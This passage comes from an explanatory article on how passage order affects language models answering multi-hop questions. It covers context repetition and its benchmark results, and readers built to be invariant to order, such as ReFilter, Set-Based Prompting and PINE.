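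Averaging the model's probabilities over several orders worked better. Averaging over eight random orders cut the worst-case loss to 3.5 points and raised average accuracy slightly, to 68.7%, but required eight runs per question. Scoring each option alone, then averaging over rotations of a shortlist, eliminated the loss but processed 14 to 32 times as many tokens as a single run.

### Repeating the passages

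Yu and colleagues proposed a remedy called context repetition, which gives the model the same passages two or more times and works even when the model's internals are inaccessible. They proved that if there are k supporting passages, repeating them k times includes every possible order of those passages, ignoring the text in between.

With two passages A and B, two copies give A B A B. The order A B is already there, and taking B from the first copy and A from the second gives B A. With three passages, three copies give

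A B C | A B C | A B C

To get C B A, we take C from the first copy, B from the second and A from the third. We can get any order of k passages from k copies in the same way, by taking the first passage we want from the first copy, the second from the second copy, and so on. Fewer copies are often enough. Two copies contain five of the six orders of three passages, all except C B A, and 12 of the 24 orders of four.

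The proof shows only that the repeated text contains a helpful order. It does not show that the model uses that order, and the text contains the unhelpful orders as well. Repetition also lets every token in the second copy attend to the entire first copy, so a causal model can process each passage with access to all the others, much as a bidirectional model does.

Results by question type help distinguish between these explanations. The table shows the average change in F1 across five models, including GPT-4o mini, compared with a single copy. All four question types have two supporting passages.

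| Question type | Two copies | Three copies |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, bridge | +5.7 | +10.6 |
| HotpotQA, comparison | −1.3 | +5.0 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA, compositional | +9.5 | +12.6 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA, comparison | +3.6 | +5.2 |

Questions with a chain gained more than comparisons, as we would expect if order mattered. But order cannot account for all of the benefit. Two copies already contain both orders of two passages, yet a third raised F1 on HotpotQA's bridge questions by another 4.9 points. Comparisons, which have no forward order, also gained in most cases.

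Yu and colleagues also changed the order of the second copy. On compositional questions, Llama 3.1 8B scored 38.1 without repetition, 48.2 with an identical copy, 51.3 with a shuffled copy and 50.7 with a reversed one. These scores don't show why repetition helps, because two copies of two passages contain both orders however each copy is arranged. A better test would separate questions by their original passage order. Two-hop questions already in forward order should gain little if repetition works by supplying that order, but they should gain too if it works as a second reading.

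The largest gain was on 2WikiMultihopQA questions that compare the results of two chains, where a second copy raised Llama's F1 from 34.9 to 65.1. Mistral 7B scored 44.1 on compositional questions when the second copy appeared in the user's message, but 27.8 when it appeared as part of the model's own reply. When the models reasoned step by step, a second copy raised F1 on these questions by an average of 2.6 points, compared with 9.5 when they didn't. Written reasoning may already provide some of the same benefit as the second copy.

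The main drawback of repeating the input is the added length. A typical MuSiQue input has about 1,800 words, so a second copy brings it to 3,600. The number of token pairs in attention grows with the square of the length, so it roughly quadruples. Too many copies can also reduce accuracy. In a task where models had to trace lists of numbers backwards, repetition raised accuracy by 30 to 70 points, but after many repetitions Qwen2.5 7B began to do worse unless the researchers removed the irrelevant lists.

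### When order carries meaning

When two undated reports describe a player's transfers, the player's current club can depend on which report comes last. An invariant reader gives the same answer for both orders, so it can be right for at most one of them. The same applies when a passage corrects an earlier one without mentioning it.

Some retrieval methods put excerpts from one document back in their original order, which would also be pointless if the reader ignored that order.

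*ReFilter* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) encodes retrieved passages separately and adds a weighted sum of their vectors to a language model's hidden state. This sum could have been order-invariant, but *ReFilter* multiplies each token's weight by a learned value for its position. The model can then learn that highly ranked passages tend to be more useful, but it may also give too much weight to a misleading passage because the retriever ranked it first.

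Information about order can often go in the text instead, for example by including each report's date. McIlroy-Young and colleagues point out that numbering the answer options similarly reveals the order that their method otherwise hides.

A reader could treat several excerpts from one document as a single unit, keeping their order and ignoring only the order of the documents. Set-Based Prompting and PINE both allow this, since a unit can be any length. Given three excerpts from a team history and one separate news report, a fully invariant reader would treat all 24 orders of the four passages alike, while a reader invariant only between documents would ignore only whether the history or the news report came first. A shuffling test on this kind of input should also move whole documents and keep the excerpts within each one in sequence.
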